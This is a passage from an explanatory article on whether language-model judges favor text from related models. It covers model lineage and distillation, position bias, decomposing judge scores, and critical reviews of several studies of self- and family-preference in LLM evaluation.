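# Favoritism among related AI models and the risk of model monocultures

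## How models come to be related, and how they judge text

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers and companies also use these models to assess text, for example to grade an essay, choose the better of two answers, or pick one of several product descriptions. Other language models wrote much of that text, and some of them are relatives of the model that assesses it, because they share an ancestor with it or learned from its output. Family favoritism is the extra support that a judging model gives to a relative's text beyond what the quality of the text explains. Several studies report it, while others find no trace of it. Research on the related problem of algorithmic monoculture concerns what happens when many decision-makers rely on one system, or on systems with a common component, so that a single bias or error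 appears in all of their decisions.

Whether two models are related sounds like a matter of record. Often it isn't, and the reason lies in how developers make them.

### From base model to product

Production starts with pretraining. The developer takes a network with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights, and adjusts them until the network assigns high probability to the text in a very large collection. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

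p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not dependably answer a question. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) note in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that a base model gives coherent responses only when prompts are written for the particular task.

Developers usually train a base model further in three stages. In instruction tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with good answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labeled. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct outputs, such as a right answer to a math problem.

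Preference training matters most for what follows because it trains a model on judgments about which answers are better. One common method trains a separate reward model r to maximize log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where x is the prompt, y_c is the chosen answer, y_r is the rejected one, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This trains r to score the chosen answer well above the rejected one. The developer then trains the language model to write text that r scores highly. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model to raise the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. In both methods, the formula is the same whether a person or another language model chose between the answers.

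All of these later stages are fine-tuning, which is training that starts from existing weights instead of from scratch. Fine-tuning is much cheaper than pretraining, which is why so many developers begin with somebody else's base model. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), in which a group of university researchers announced a chatbot, pretraining the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA took 82,000 hours of processor time, while turning it into a chatbot cost around $140.

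### Family and lineage

Some of these trees are large. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on the sharing site Hugging Face, gives the example of IBM's Granite 3.1, which has 146 derivative models, many of them made by outside developers. The study calls such a tree a family. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) instead uses "family" for the models that one provider releases, so an outsider's Granite derivative would not belong to IBM's family.

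A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under one name, such as GPT, Claude, Llama or Qwen. Lineage is a model's descent from earlier models, which can belong to other families. Members of a family need not share any weights. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, for example, comes in 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions, and because their sizes differ, neither can have started as a plain copy of the other. Family members usually do share the developer's design and methods, and much of the pretraining text.

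One model can descend from another through weights or outputs. Descent through weights happens when one model's training starts from another's parameters. Descent through outputs, called distillation, happens when a developer fine-tunes a "student" model on text that a "teacher" model wrote. Training pushes the student to give high probability to the teacher's exact tokens, so the student picks up the teacher's phrasing and layout along with whatever the teacher got right. The developer needs a collection of the teacher's conversations but not its weights, so a closed commercial model can have descendants at other companies.

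Researchers disagree about whether the second channel, distillation, counts as inheritance. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) treats a model as derived from another only if it takes over its weights, not just its architecture or code. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) also follows weights, and it leaves out merged models because they blend the parameters of two or more parents and so do not fit on a tree. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts either channel as inheritance. It ranks inheritance as a closer relation than belonging to the same family but a more distant one than being the same model, and finds that a judge's bias grows with the closeness of the relation. This broader definition seems right for a study of favoritism, since a judge sees only text, and distillation passes on text.

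A model's name, starting weights and training answers can come from different developers, as with Tülu 3, a set of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (*Tülu 3*, 2024) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and assembled 939,344 prompts with answers for instruction tuning. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the solutions to some 220,000 math problems and the answers to about 30,000 exercises in following precise instructions, and another 100,000 conversations came from users' chats with GPT-4. These three sources make up more than a third of the mix. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the roughly 35,000 Python programs. The team filtered out answers that mentioned models or their developers, but the remaining answers still have the style of the models that wrote them.

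The Allen Institute's Tülu 3 was built from the same base weights as Meta's Llama 3.1 chat models and trained on outputs from GPT-4o and, to a lesser extent, Claude. A study that sorts models by developer would treat a Llama judge and a Tülu answer as unrelated.

LMSYS made Vicuna by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared from OpenAI's ChatGPT. It computed the training loss only on ChatGPT's side of each conversation, so every token Vicuna was fine-tuned to reproduce came from ChatGPT. Vicuna therefore builds on Meta's weights but imitates ChatGPT's style. It has one parent under the rule in *Economies of Open Intelligence* and two under Li and colleagues' rule.

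The Chinese company DeepSeek built its chat model DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from the same base, DeepSeek-V3-Base, so they are related by any definition. Its smaller distilled models, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, are harder to classify. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company made them by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. They have DeepSeek's name and their outputs resemble its models' outputs, but their weights originally came from Alibaba or Meta. The tuning changed the models a great deal. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen distillation scored 72.6%, against 47.0% for a Qwen base of that size that DeepSeek had trained with long reinforcement learning but without R1's text.

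That result is about skill, and a model might get its taste from a different parent. Results from Fortier and colleagues hint that a tuned model keeps some of its base model's habits. They tuned a Llama 3.1 base on about a thousand examples, with one metaphor for each of five topics mixed in. If the base model already favored the metaphor, the tuned model used it in 48 to 92% of its attempts. After an example that compared time to a sandwich, it still called time a river. However, five to seven copies of the odd example were enough to make the model adopt it, and R1's students saw hundreds of thousands of samples from one teacher. I expect heavy distillation to override more of the base model's habits than this light tuning did, but the metaphor experiment doesn't test that.

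### How a model judges

A judge is a language model prompted to evaluate text, either by scoring or by pairwise comparison. In scoring, the judge grades a text. For Tülu 3, for example, GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Scores make it easy to rank many texts, but a five-point scale produces many ties. Pairwise comparison forces a choice, which brings out small differences, but the order of the answers can affect the verdict.

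When LMSYS tested Vicuna, it put two chatbots' answers into one prompt and had GPT-4 grade both out of ten, over 80 questions. Vicuna scored 638 points to ChatGPT's 693, and beat both plain LLaMA and the Stanford chatbot Alpaca on more than 90% of the questions. Vicuna was trained on text from ChatGPT, which, like GPT-4, was made by OpenAI, and this connection to the judge might have raised its score. The connection probably doesn't explain the win over Alpaca, which was also trained on an OpenAI model's output. A test with only one judge can't show whether the connection had an effect, and LMSYS itself called the test "fun and non-scientific".

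How far to trust a model's verdict depends on the question. DeepSeek had GPT-4o label R1's replies as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and found over 95% agreement with people on a sample. Open-ended quality is harder to judge. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used a panel of judges from four open model families. The panel matched a human consensus on 57.1% of items, while always guessing the most common label would have matched 42.1%. The two human annotators agreed with each other on only 266 of 400 items.

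Order matters because judges have a position bias, a tendency to choose the answer in a given place whatever it says. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, a 2023 paper that grew out of the Vicuna test, describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 answered each question twice, producing two similar answers with little reason to prefer either. Every judge showed a strong bias, and most favored whichever answer came first.

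The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the answers swapped. If the verdicts conflict, the pair counts as a tie, as the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) explains. Awuni and colleagues had every pair judged in both orders. Their 194 prompts, six pairings of model families, two orders and four judges produced 9,312 judgments. The answer in first place won 77.8% of the time, and swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs.

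The Gemma judge's 78.8% conflict rate is too high to be explained by uncertainty alone. If a judge were merely unsure and picked a given text with probability p regardless of its position, two independent verdicts would conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. A rate above 50% therefore means that order is influencing the choice. Swapping the order cancels a pure habit of picking the first answer, but it also loses information, because a judge with a mild preference for one text and a strong bias toward the first position will produce a tie.

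To build training data for R1, DeepSeek instead queried DeepSeek-V3 four times about each pair, assigned the positions at random each time, and averaged the results. If the four random assignments are independent, one pair in eight will still have the same order every time, so this method controls position bias only on average.

### How familiar a text is to its judge

The product formula for text probability also works on text that the model did not write. A researcher feeds the judge a finished answer and records the probability it assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. The average of the logarithms of these probabilities is the judge-side likelihood. If a judge gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the likelihood is (ln 0.8 + ln 0.5 + ln 0.1) / 3, or about −1.07. Values nearer zero mean more familiar text. The calculation involves no random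 sampling, so anyone with the same weights and text can reproduce the number.

Awuni and colleagues computed the average log-probability that each judge assigned to the tokens in the first 400 characters of every answer. The average was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other families, even though no judge saw its own text. These averages correspond to a probability of about one half for a typical token in an answer from the same family and about one quarter in an answer from another family. They measure familiarity rather than quality, since a dull sentence is often more predictable than a good one, but a judge may mistake familiarity for quality.

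### Where the verdicts count

Public leaderboards are the most visible use of judge models. AlpacaEval 2.0, with 805 questions, and Arena-Hard, with 500, rank models by how often a judge model prefers their answers. Li and colleagues point out that developers have commonly used GPT-4 both as the judge and to write training data, so the judge is related to many of the models it ranks. The median gap between adjacent models was only 1.09 percentage points in the AlpacaEval top ten that Awuni and colleagues examined.

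Both formats can also be used for decisions about people and goods. A hiring screen can score an application letter, and a shopping agent can choose between two sellers' descriptions. An applicant or seller who drafts with a chatbot then has a stake in whether that chatbot is related to the model judging the text.

Using a model's judgments as training data has the furthest-reaching effect, because the judgments shape another model. DeepSeek-V3's judgments produced 66,000 pairs for the reward model that scored R1's helpfulness, so R1 took on some of its sibling's preferences. GPT-4o's ratings produced most of Tülu 3's 354,192 preference pairs. To check how much the choice of judge mattered, Lambert and colleagues had five models label the same 10,000 prompts and trained on each set of labels. The average benchmark score varied little, from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o.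 However, most of those benchmarks have right answers, so they would mostly miss a judge that taught a preference for its own style.

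## Telling favoritism toward relatives from other reasons for a high score

When a Llama model grades essays and gives its highest marks to those by another Llama model, the cause may be family favoritism, meaning the relationship raised the marks, or the other model may have written the best essays.

Four things besides better essays could produce those marks. The judge may give everyone high marks. The pile may include the judge's own essays, and own-model preference, the extra support a judge gives to text it wrote itself, then raises the family's average. The competing essays may be written by people, and models from all developers tend to prefer model-written text, whether or not a relative wrote it. If the judge picks winners from pairs in which the relative's essay always comes first, position bias alone could produce the high score.

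### Splitting a score into parts

Awuni and colleagues separate most of these causes with a standard statistical decomposition. Let P(j, c) be the support that judge j gives to author c, either as an average score or as the share of comparisons that c wins. Then

P(j, c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc

Here μ is the average score over all judges and authors. The judge effect a_j is judge j's general leniency or severity. The author effect b_c is how well author c does with the judges as a whole. The interaction γ_jc is whatever remains. If a judge is 3 points more generous than average and an author is 10 points stronger than average, the expected score is 13 points above μ. If the actual score is 18 points above μ, the interaction is 5. To make the split unique, the judge effects must sum to zero, as must the author effects, the interactions for each judge, and the interactions for each author.

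Family favoritism is the interaction term γ_jc when the judge and author are different models of the same family or lineage, after removing any remaining difference in quality. A judge's leniency goes into a_j. Better answers raise b_c because every competent judge scores them higher, and shared taste also goes into b_c if all judges have it to the same degree. Own-model preference is also an interaction, so researchers have to exclude every case in which a judge scores its own text.

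Position bias has no separate term, and in a badly designed test it can distort any of the other terms. Showing each pair in both orders cancels it, though the resulting ties hide part of any real favoritism.

### Rows and columns

In an invented example, model families A and B each supply one model that writes and a different model that judges, so no judge sees its own text. Both judges compare the same pairs of texts in both orders.

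| | Wins for A's text | Wins for B's text |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70% | 30% |
| Judge B | 60% | 40% |

Comparing the scores in a single judge's row is a misleading test for bias because it doesn't separate favoritism from the strength of the models being judged. Judge A gives its relative 70% and the rival 30%, so it looks biased toward its relative by 40 points. Judge B gives its relative 40% and the rival 60%, so it looks biased against its relative by 20 points. But A's relative scores higher than B's with both judges, and this strength makes judge A look more biased than it is and hides judge B's bias toward its own relative.

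Comparing the win rates within each column removes the effect of the author's strength, because the author stays the same. A's text wins 70% of the time when its relative is the judge and 60% when the outsider is, a gap of 10 points. B's text wins 40% of the time with its relative and 30% with the outsider, also a gap of 10 points.

In the formula, μ is 50 and both judge effects are zero, since every comparison has exactly one winner. The author effects are +15 for A and −15 for B. The interaction is +5 for related pairs and −5 for unrelated ones. The row gap is 2 × (15 + 5) = 40 for judge A and 2 × (−15 + 5) = −20 for judge B. The column gap is 2 × 5 = 10 for both.

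The factor of 2 arises because interactions in a column add up to zero, so if the related judge is at +5, the outsider must be at −5. With n families, the n − 1 outsiders split the negative amount, and the column gap is n/(n − 1) times the interaction, or 4/3 times for four families. A paper that reports column gaps will therefore give a different number for the same bias than one that reports interactions.

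The row error is large in real data. When Awuni and colleagues scored their four families along the rows, the bias scores correlated at 0.95 with the families' general strength as authors. Qwen, the strongest, looked heavily biased at 0.160, and Yi, the weakest, looked unbiased at −0.004. Both families scored 0.076 when measured down the columns.

The column comparison alone cannot show how much each judge favors its relative. In the invented table, the two gaps must be equal because there are only two families and each comparison has one winner. If A's text deserves to win 65% of the time, each judge favors its relative by 5 points. If it deserves 60%, judge B is fair and judge A favors its relative by 10. If it deserves 70%, judge A is fair and judge B favors its relative by 10. Only evidence from outside the table, such as human verdicts, can show which case holds. Adding families narrows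 the possibilities, but γ still measures each judge against the rest of the panel.

A positive γ can also arise without favoritism. Related models probably know many of the same things, so a judge may recognize a relative's correct answer to an obscure question that an unrelated judge marks wrong. A judge also seems likely to accept some of a relative's wrong answers because it has the same misconceptions. That counts as favoritism under the definition, since the support exceeds what the quality of the answer explains, even if the shared mistake is the only reason for it. Telling these two cases apart requires questions with checkable answers.

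### OpenAI's nine points

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *League of LLMs*, report a score gap that is easy to mistake for a measurement of favoritism. Eight models took turns setting questions, answering them, and marking each other's answers against the question-setter's reference answer. No model marked its own work. In programming, the three OpenAI judges (GPT-4.1, o1 and o3-mini) gave answers from their own family an average of 79.94 out of 100 and all other answers 70.94, a statistically significant gap. The gap for the two DeepSeek judges (R1 and V3) was only 0.85, which was not significant.

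The ban on self-marking removes own-model preference, but both gaps are still row comparisons. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's gap might come partly from the strength of its models. They did not work out how much, but their published averages make it possible. Each model's average covers all judges, so subtracting the marks from a family's own judges leaves the marks from everyone else. The rows for the other judges in the table below come from that subtraction.

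| Judges | Answers from the family | All other answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's three, on OpenAI | 79.94 | 70.94 | 9.00 |
| The other five, on OpenAI | 76.52 | 69.48 | 7.04 |
| DeepSeek's two, on DeepSeek | 68.77 | 67.92 | 0.85 |
| The other six, on DeepSeek | 73.21 | 75.00 | −1.79 |

OpenAI's judges put OpenAI's answers about nine points ahead, but judges from other developers also put them about seven points ahead, so only about two points could be favoritism. The DeepSeek judges showed a small gap because DeepSeek's answers were slightly weaker than the rest, according to the other judges. Compared with those judges, the DeepSeek judges put DeepSeek's answers 2.6 points higher, a difference at least as large as OpenAI's.

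The DeepSeek rows also show why a plain column comparison is not enough when judges give marks instead of choosing winners. The DeepSeek judges marked their family's answers 4.4 points lower than the other judges did, but they marked everybody else's answers 7.1 points lower, so the low marks for relatives reflect strictness rather than bias against them. The analysis has to subtract that strictness, whereas a forced choice between two texts removes it automatically.

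These results do not establish that either family's judges favor relatives. Guo and colleagues did not test the differences of 2.0 and 2.6 points for significance, and DeepSeek's in-family average comes from only 70 marks, because it includes only R1's marks for V3 and V3's marks for R1. The experiment also had no measure of answer quality other than the models' marks. People checked the questions and reference answers but did not score the models' answers.

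### Preference that the answers earn

Much of the research on biased model judges looks at how they score their own text, where favoritism can also be confused with other reasons for a high score. Several research groups have re-examined these findings, and their methods and mistakes matter for studying favoritism toward related models too.

One solution is to use questions with an answer key. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used 500 math problems, the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, and coding tasks that a program can check. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven rivals, in both orders. Models that solved more problems were more accurate judges. They also chose their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 across the three tasks.

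Most of that preference was justified because the preferred answers were usually correct. Chen and colleagues looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right. On the math problems, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was right 96.57% of the time. For Llama-3.3-70B the figure was about 95%. But when the rival had the right answer, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own wrong one 86% of the time.

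The two Qwen figures are consistent because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose that in 1,000 such pairs the judge's own answer is right in 960 and the rival's in 40. If the judge picks itself in all 960 pairs where it is right and in 34 of the 40 where it is wrong, it has voted for itself 994 times, and 97% of those votes are correct. It has also chosen its own wrong answer in 85% of the pairs where the rival was right. A judge that always chose itself without reading the answers would still be right in 96% of its self-votes. The high percentage of correct self-votes therefore mostly reflects how good the model is at math, and the 86% is the better measure of the judge.

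Chen and colleagues counted only a judge's preference for its own exact text. They mention that future work could explore a broader notion, preference for models of the same family.

### Is it the author or the question?

Even the 86% may have little to do with authorship. A model that got a problem wrong is likely to grade answers to it poorly, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* On questions where the judge's answer was worse than a rival's, they measured the probability that the judge voted for its own answer. They then replaced the judge's answer with a third model's answer that was also worse than the rival's, and measured the probability again. Any drop measures the effect of the judge's own authorship.

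They applied this control to four earlier studies, covering 16 models, 9 datasets and 37,448 pairs. The judges supported the stand-in's bad answers almost as much as their own. The control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong math answers an average probability of 54.1%, 20 points more than it gave the stand-ins' answers, but it had only 20 such problems. Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers 32.9%, nearly 5 points less than it gave the stand-ins'.

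The remaining self-preference was concentrated in larger models and certain tasks. On MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B still had an excess of 23 points. Roytburg and colleagues say they do not dispute that self-preference exists. They also retested a remedy proposed by Chen and colleagues, in which the judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Measured against the control, it helped only inconsistently, and some Qwen models became more partial to their own answers.

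They attribute the shared 89.6% to judges' uncertainty on hard questions. That seems plausible, but a judge that confidently holds a misconception would also support any answer that repeats it. The control shows that authorship mattered little, but it provides less evidence about why the judge went wrong.

The control can hide favoritism toward related models. Roytburg and colleagues matched stand-ins by whether their answers won or lost, without regard to descent, so the stand-in for a large Qwen judge can be a smaller Qwen. If the judge favors its relatives, the control subtracts that favoritism along with the noise. The 10.4% could then understate how much judges favor themselves and their relatives. Comparing a version of the control that uses only unrelated stand-ins with one that uses only relatives would measure family favoritism directly.

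### The problem of the referee

Essays and summaries have no answer key, so researchers often use other models as judges. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) did this, calling the other models' verdicts "gold judgments". Once these were taken into account, Qwen2.5-72B's high scores for its own answers seemed to reflect quality more than bias. Some self-preference remained, but it was already present in pretrained models, and later training did not strengthen it.

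The referee in a test of favoritism can itself be related to the judges being tested. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated an earlier study of news summaries, they used GPT-5 to decide which summaries were better and tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as judges. On the two datasets, GPT-4 gave its own losing summaries about 18 and 23 points less support than it gave the losing summaries of other models. GPT-4 may really underrate its own summaries in this task. But if GPT-5 favored GPT models, their summaries would lose only when they were clearly bad, and a GPT judge would have good reason to give them little support. That is speculation, but it would produce a gap in the same direction.

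Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to exclude relatives of the models that scored answer quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 tasks, and two answers within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale counted as equal in quality. The test still included Google's Gemma models, although Google also makes Gemini. Each model tested as a judge then compared its own answers with equal ones by other models, in both orders. The bias score is the share of these pairs in which the judge chose its own answer both times, minus the share of pairs by two other models in which it twice chose an arbitrarily designated answer.

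Eight judges had positive scores, nine had negative ones, and three were near zero. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a score of +0.307. At the negative end, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.229. Models from the same developer could have scores with opposite signs, as with DeepSeek-V3.2 (+0.226) and DeepSeek-R1-0528 (−0.097). So how a judge treats its own text is a poor guide to how it treats its relatives' text, or to how a relative will judge.

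The size of these scores is harder to trust than their variety. The baseline measures how consistently a judge keeps its verdict when the order of the texts changes, and some judges rarely did. Llama-3.2-3B scored almost exactly zero because it chose the same designated text in both orders in only 0.7% of pairs, whether or not the text was its own. R1's baseline was 10.5%, so its score could not have fallen below −0.105 however biased it was against its own answers.

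A more serious problem is that the method is still a row comparison. It removes the author effect only as far as the two referees' scores capture it, and those scores differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin that counted as equal. In a check on deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with the automatic sorting into equal and unequal pairs 79.8% of the time. If most judges rate LongCat's style higher than GPT-5 and Gemini do, LongCat will appear to prefer itself. Yang and colleagues could test this by checking how often the other 19 judges chose LongCat's answers in the same pairs.

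### Taking away the text, then adding a label

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the influence of writing style by having models select story ingredients instead of writing text. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 items from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence ingredients, such as events and characters. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four criteria, without knowing which model had made each one.

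Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, and Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points. But nearly every judge scored Kimi's selections highly, so Chae and colleagues estimated own-model preference while adjusting for each judge's severity and each selector's quality. This amounts to the four-part formula with a single interaction for a judge's own work. The estimate was +0.181 with all ten judges and +0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighboring scores for every criterion.

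Individual judges can have a preference even when the average is zero. When the researchers kept all ten judges and let the preference vary between them, they again found no significant average effect, but the judges differed widely, with a standard deviation of roughly half a point. This variation resembles the mix of positive and negative scores among Yang and colleagues' 20 judges.

In a second experiment, the researchers paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally and told the judge where each had come from, sometimes falsely. The labels read only "your own selection" or "another language model". When labeled "your own selection", the judge's real selections averaged 4.92 and other models' selections averaged 4.91. When labeled "another language model", they averaged 4.50 and 4.48. The "your own selection" label raised scores by about 0.4 points, with an increase for all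 ten judges, while the true source made no significant difference.

A judge can therefore favor what it believes to be its own work without favoring its actual work. This matters for any test that displays authors' names, because judges can also respond to a name's reputation. Chae and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the label "Claude" raised scores from judges from several companies, while "Gemini" lowered them. If every judge scores text higher when it is labeled "Claude", the label has changed the author effect, and only an extra rise from Claude judges would be favoritism. Their own labels distinguished self from other but did not include one such as "a model from your family", so the size of a family label's effect is unknown.

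## How much judges favor models of their own family

The two best-controlled studies of family favoritism measure quality differently, one with human raters and the other with judges from other families. Both found that some judges slightly favor models of their own family, but their results for Llama conflict.

### Human raters as the yardstick

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer the same 596 prompts and then grade all 5,364 answers, including their own. The nine were three Claude models (Claude 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, and two Mistral models. About a third of the prompts asked for a summary of a news article, and the rest were open questions. Three trained people also graded each answer on the same six criteria, including helpfulness, completeness and correctness.

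The researchers then fitted this formula to the models' grades:

score = α + δ_j + β_j · h + s_j · [own text] + λ_F · [relative's text] + η_d + error

Here h is the average human grade for the answer, δ_j is judge j's leniency, and β_j is how closely the judge's grades follow the human ones. The term η_d adjusts for criteria on which models generally grade higher or lower. Each bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the judge's own text does not count as a relative's. The term s_j measures the judge's preference for its own answers, and λ_F measures favoritism within each family F. Suppose β_j is 0.8 and s_j is 0.25, with the other terms at zero. An answer that people rate at 0.5 then gets 0.40 from the judge if an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

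GPT and Claude judges gave other models in their family higher scores than the human grades justified, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The two older Claude models showed almost no preference for their own text but still favored other Claude models, so family favoritism isn't simply a weaker form of a model's preference for its own text.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues plot their estimates of family preference without stating the values, but they do indicate the size of own-model preference. Most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, the maximum, so even a small bonus can change the ranking. A gap of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, for example, would be about the size of the bonus that a judge like these gave itself.

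The human grades are the weak point. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, averaged only 0.28. Both figures can be right because most grades were high, and three raters who each gave the top grade at random 93% of the time would all agree about 80% of the time. Agreement was better on helpfulness and completeness (alpha 0.47 each) and worst on conciseness, faithfulness and logical robustness (about 0.15).

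Noisy human grades can create the appearance of favoritism. If h captures only part of the real difference between two answers, the formula under-corrects for quality, and a family that writes good answers will look favored by its own judges. The formula also has no term for the author, so if all models share a preference for GPT-style answers that people don't have, that preference could inflate the GPT family's λ.

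One of the study's checks addresses both worries. For one family at a time, the researchers removed its answers and verdicts from the data and replaced the human grades with the average of its judges' grades. If a taste common to all models had produced the family effect, this replacement should have shrunk it, but the effect stayed substantial for GPT and Claude. It also persisted when the researchers controlled for answer length and when they removed the weakest models. In a separate dataset graded by crowdworkers, GPT-4 again favored a relative, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

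The statistical tests are lenient, however. The study counts an estimate as significant at the 10% level, and the standard errors it describes don't account for nine judges grading the same answer on six criteria. The true uncertainty is probably larger than the plotted intervals, so the repeated checks are stronger evidence that GPT and Claude favor their own families than any one interval is.

### Judges from other families as the yardstick

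Awuni and colleagues used the column comparison described earlier, which doesn't need human grades. They tested four model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, from the Chinese company 01.AI. They piloted a fifth, Falcon, but dropped it under rules they set before computing any bias score. Ties made up 88.5% of the Falcon judge's verdicts, against an average of 3.4% for the others.

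| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three | Lift in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 (5.6 to 11.1) |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.3) |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.2) |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 (0.7 to 6.0) |

The average lift is 6.7 points, and all four lifts are statistically significant. The corresponding interaction terms, which compare each judge with the whole panel, range from 2.6 to 6.3 points.

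The study then tests whether differences in quality could explain the lifts. It starts with a regression whose only predictor is whether judge and author are related, then adds each family's overall strength, the answers' length, their similarity to the judge's style, and the type of prompt. With these additions, the coefficient for relatedness rises slightly, from 0.270 to 0.301. A coefficient of 0.301 means a judge would pick its relative's answer over an otherwise equal one about 57% of the time.

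This stability is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the controls could not have changed the result. Every pair of answers went to all four judges. One judge was related to the first answer, one to the second, and two to neither, so the better answer was judged by a related model exactly as often as the worse one. This design makes relatedness uncorrelated with any control that describes only the texts, such as strength or length.

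The human check has the same limitation. Adding the human verdict on 248 pairs raised the coefficient from 0.370 to 0.382, and small rises like this are normal when this kind of regression gains a useful predictor that is unrelated to the others. It would be more informative to use the human labels to check which answers received the related judge's extra votes. If those votes went mainly to answers that people also preferred, the judge may be better at recognizing its relative's good answers, but if they went just as often to answers that people rejected, the judge is favoring its relative.

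Controls that vary by judge are more informative. Style similarity had no predictive value, but the measure captured broad meaning and style and would have missed formatting habits. Controlling for judge-side likelihood cut the coefficient by 61%.

### How stable is the 6.7?

The lift was 6.2 points on 62 prompts that Awuni and colleagues had set aside for confirmation. They also tried 72 combinations of analysis choices, such as how to count ties and which prompts to use, and all of them gave a positive lift, from 3.9 to 23.1 points. The direction is well supported for these four families, but the size depends a good deal on the method.

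Awuni and colleagues repeated the judging with the smaller model from each family, at full numerical precision, and got 6.6 points. That result probably includes judges' preference for their own answers, because the study has two sizes of model per family but only one answer per family to each prompt. If the large judges never saw their own text, as the study's design requires, then the small models wrote the answers, and the small judges in the repeat were comparing their own answers with other models'.

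The other result may make the effect look more fragile than it is. Leaving out the Qwen judge reduces the lift from 6.7 to 3.7 points, while leaving out any other judge raises it above 7. The test subtracts the average of all unrelated pairings from the average of all related ones. Without the Qwen judge, Qwen's answers, the strongest in the study, appear only in unrelated pairings and raise that average. This is another form of the row error. Subtracting the strength of each family's answers, which the study reports, brings the lift back to about 6.5 points.

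A similar distortion may affect one of the highest estimates, a lift of 21.1 points, which comes from keeping only pairs in which the judge chose the same answer in both orders. Some increase is expected, because the main analysis counts the other pairs as ties, which hides some real preference. But the Qwen judge reversed itself least often and contributes many more of the remaining pairs than the Gemma judge, so the subset is no longer balanced.

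Awuni and colleagues also found that a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates gave a different outcome from a balanced panel, with one judge from each family, in 18.5% of pairs. Favoritism can't explain all of these differences, because any change of judges changes some verdicts. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed 2.2% to 13.4% of outcomes. A panel of only Gemma judges differed from the balanced panel in 58.3% of pairs, but Gemma's judge mostly followed the order in which the answers appeared.

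### Grading against a checklist

Some evaluations break quality into yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an answer avoids commas or whether a program passes a given test, which should leave less room for taste. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested twelve models from the Gemma 3, Llama 4, Qwen 3, GPT and Claude 4.5 families as both authors and judges in this format.

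A program can check the criteria in two of the study's three benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with precise instructions, and LiveCodeBench supplied 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests. The third, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and criteria written by people. A program can't check those criteria, so the study used the majority vote of five judges, one from each family, as the reference.

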